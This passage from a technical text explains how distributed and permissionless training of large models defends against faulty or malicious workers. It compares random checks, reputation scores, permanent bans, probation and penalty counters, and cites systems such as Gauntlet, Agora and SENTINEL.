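Reputation scores need less recomputation. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe two earlier examples. Zeno ranks workers by the estimated drop in loss from their update and by the update's size, while ByGARS weights each worker by a score based on a separate dataset. Gupta and Vaidya suggest using a score to check workers with poor records more often.

If the server checks trusted workers less often, an attacker can benefit from building a good record first. For example, if the server checks new workers with probability 10% and trusted ones with probability 1%, a worker that first earns trust gets 99 bad gradients through on average before a check catches it, instead of nine. The server can limit this by keeping the rate of random checks high enough for all workers and using the score only to add checks.

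Open training runs already use scores. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced a scoring and payment system called Gauntlet and used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. Anyone with an internet connection could contribute without approval or identification. *Covenant-72B* (2026) used the same system for a 72-billion-parameter model. In each round, a validator applies the updates of some workers and measures the loss on a small amount of data before and after. It also runs quick tests on all workers, such as whether they are in sync with the current model. A ranking kept across rounds reduces the effect of luck in any single round and helps determine whose updates are used.

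The validator also compares how much a worker's update helps on the data assigned to that worker with how much it helps on other data. A worker whose update helps more on the other data gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's update instead of doing its own training.

A ranking lets a worker regain its standing after a period of bad updates, which suits intermittent faults. But a worker that sends one bad update in a hundred can keep a high rank through the other 99, so the server must also limit how much a highly ranked worker can do in a single round.

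### Bans without a server

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) combines random checks with permanent bans. The workers have no trusted server, so they average their gradients among themselves, using centred clipping to limit the effect of bad ones. Each worker first publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that commits it to that gradient. After the round, a random draw that no worker can predict or control picks $m$ validators. Each validator recomputes another worker's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own, and accuses that worker if the hashes differ. All workers then repeat the calculation and ban the accused if the accusation was true, or the accuser if it was false.

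The convergence proof assumes a fixed Byzantine set. Each Byzantine worker can then break the rules only a limited number of times on average before an honest validator catches it. Leaving out constants, the number of rounds needed to bring the squared gradient below $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{L\Delta}{\varepsilon}+\frac{L\Delta\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^2}+\frac{n^2\delta\sigma^2}{m\varepsilon},$$

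with $L$ and $\Delta$ as in the earlier bounds. The last term comes from the faults. It grows more slowly than the noise term as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so for very accurate training the faults cost practically nothing extra. Worker momentum has no such advantage, because faults multiply its noise term. But with 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and one check per round, the last term is the smaller one only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $L\Delta/100{,}000$.

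Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of which behaved correctly for 1,000 steps and then attacked together. With one validator, each attacker had a 1 in 16 chance of being checked at each step, and the validator at first had a 9 in 15 chance of being honest, so an attacker would last about 27 steps on average. In the experiments, all seven were usually removed within 150 steps. Two validators, using an eighth of the computation, were enough together with strong clipping to counter every attack tested. When the attackers tampered only once every ten steps, each attack lasted ten times as long but did less damage at its peak, and one validator was enough.

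The rules can remove loyal workers for accidental faults. The fingerprints have to match exactly, so one flipped bit or a rounding difference between two GPUs can get a loyal worker banned. A worker that does not receive the data it was promised can have the sender removed, but only by leaving as well. This rule is sensible if loyal workers never fail, because every such complaint then removes at least one Byzantine worker. But if a bad connection loses a message between two loyal workers, the rule may remove both.

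On an open network, a banned attacker can return under a new name, so Gorbunov and colleagues put newcomers on probation. The other workers ignore a newcomer's gradients until randomly chosen validators have approved enough of them. If a newcomer needs ten approvals in a network of 100 workers, with two checks per round and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, probation lasts about 556 rounds. An attacker that splits one machine between two names, and computes half the gradients for each, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting a given name through ten checks. Attacks can still recur after each probation, so probation must be long enough for the model to recover between attacks. This part of the method has no convergence proof.

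After probation, a single missing entry in a worker's public record leads to a ban. That rule would be unworkable in a run like the one Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora*. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters, and the operators counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures. A gatekeeper verifies each newcomer's software and limits how fast new machines join. This helps keep out tampered programs, but a machine with a defective chip can pass the test because its software is correct. In smaller tests, training deteriorated when fewer than about 85% of nodes took part in the averaging, and recovered fully after the failing nodes were removed.

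### Permanent removal or a second chance

A permanent ban works well against a determined attacker, which gets about nine bad gradients through at $c=10\%$ before it is banned. It works badly when every machine in a cluster fails occasionally. If each of 100 workers fails in 0.1% of rounds, a server that bans every worker it catches loses half of them in about 6,900 rounds at the same $c$, and it loses 999 good gradients for each bad one it avoids. Where a few defective chips cause the failures, as in ByteDance's clusters, removing those chips is the right response, but they should be repaired rather than blacklisted.

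Suspending workers for 100 rounds would keep those with rare faults in the cluster, and they would lose about 1% of their time. But a worker that tampers in every round would keep returning and get about 820 bad gradients through in 10,000 rounds. If the suspension doubles each time, that worker gets only about seven periods in the cluster and 63 bad gradients through. A worker with rare faults is suspended about once in the same 10,000 rounds, so the doubling hardly affects it.

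*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty counter instead. It is for training in which each worker holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next worker. Trusted verifiers compare these results with a running average for the same layers. A worker gets one penalty point for each suspicious message and is removed at five points, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel a point. A worker is banned immediately if its results deviate by more than 100 times the permitted size.

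This counter separates rare faults from frequent ones sharply. A worker lasts about 880 steps on average if small violations occur at random in 1% of steps, and about 10 million steps if they occur in 0.1%.

Second chances also matter because detectors make mistakes. In one of Dolatabadi and colleagues' tests with a mixture of attacks, about one in six workers identified as malicious was honest. In another, where attackers sent results that were 100 steps old, five in eight were honest. Some attacks that flipped the signs of gradients escaped detection, although they raised the final loss only from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. Sending zeros instead of a layer's results would have raised the loss to 11.8, but the verifiers banned workers that did this after about six steps.

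An attacker that knows the rule can commit one small violation every 101 steps and never reach two points. It gains little, because the verifier detects each violation and replaces the affected gradients with its running average.
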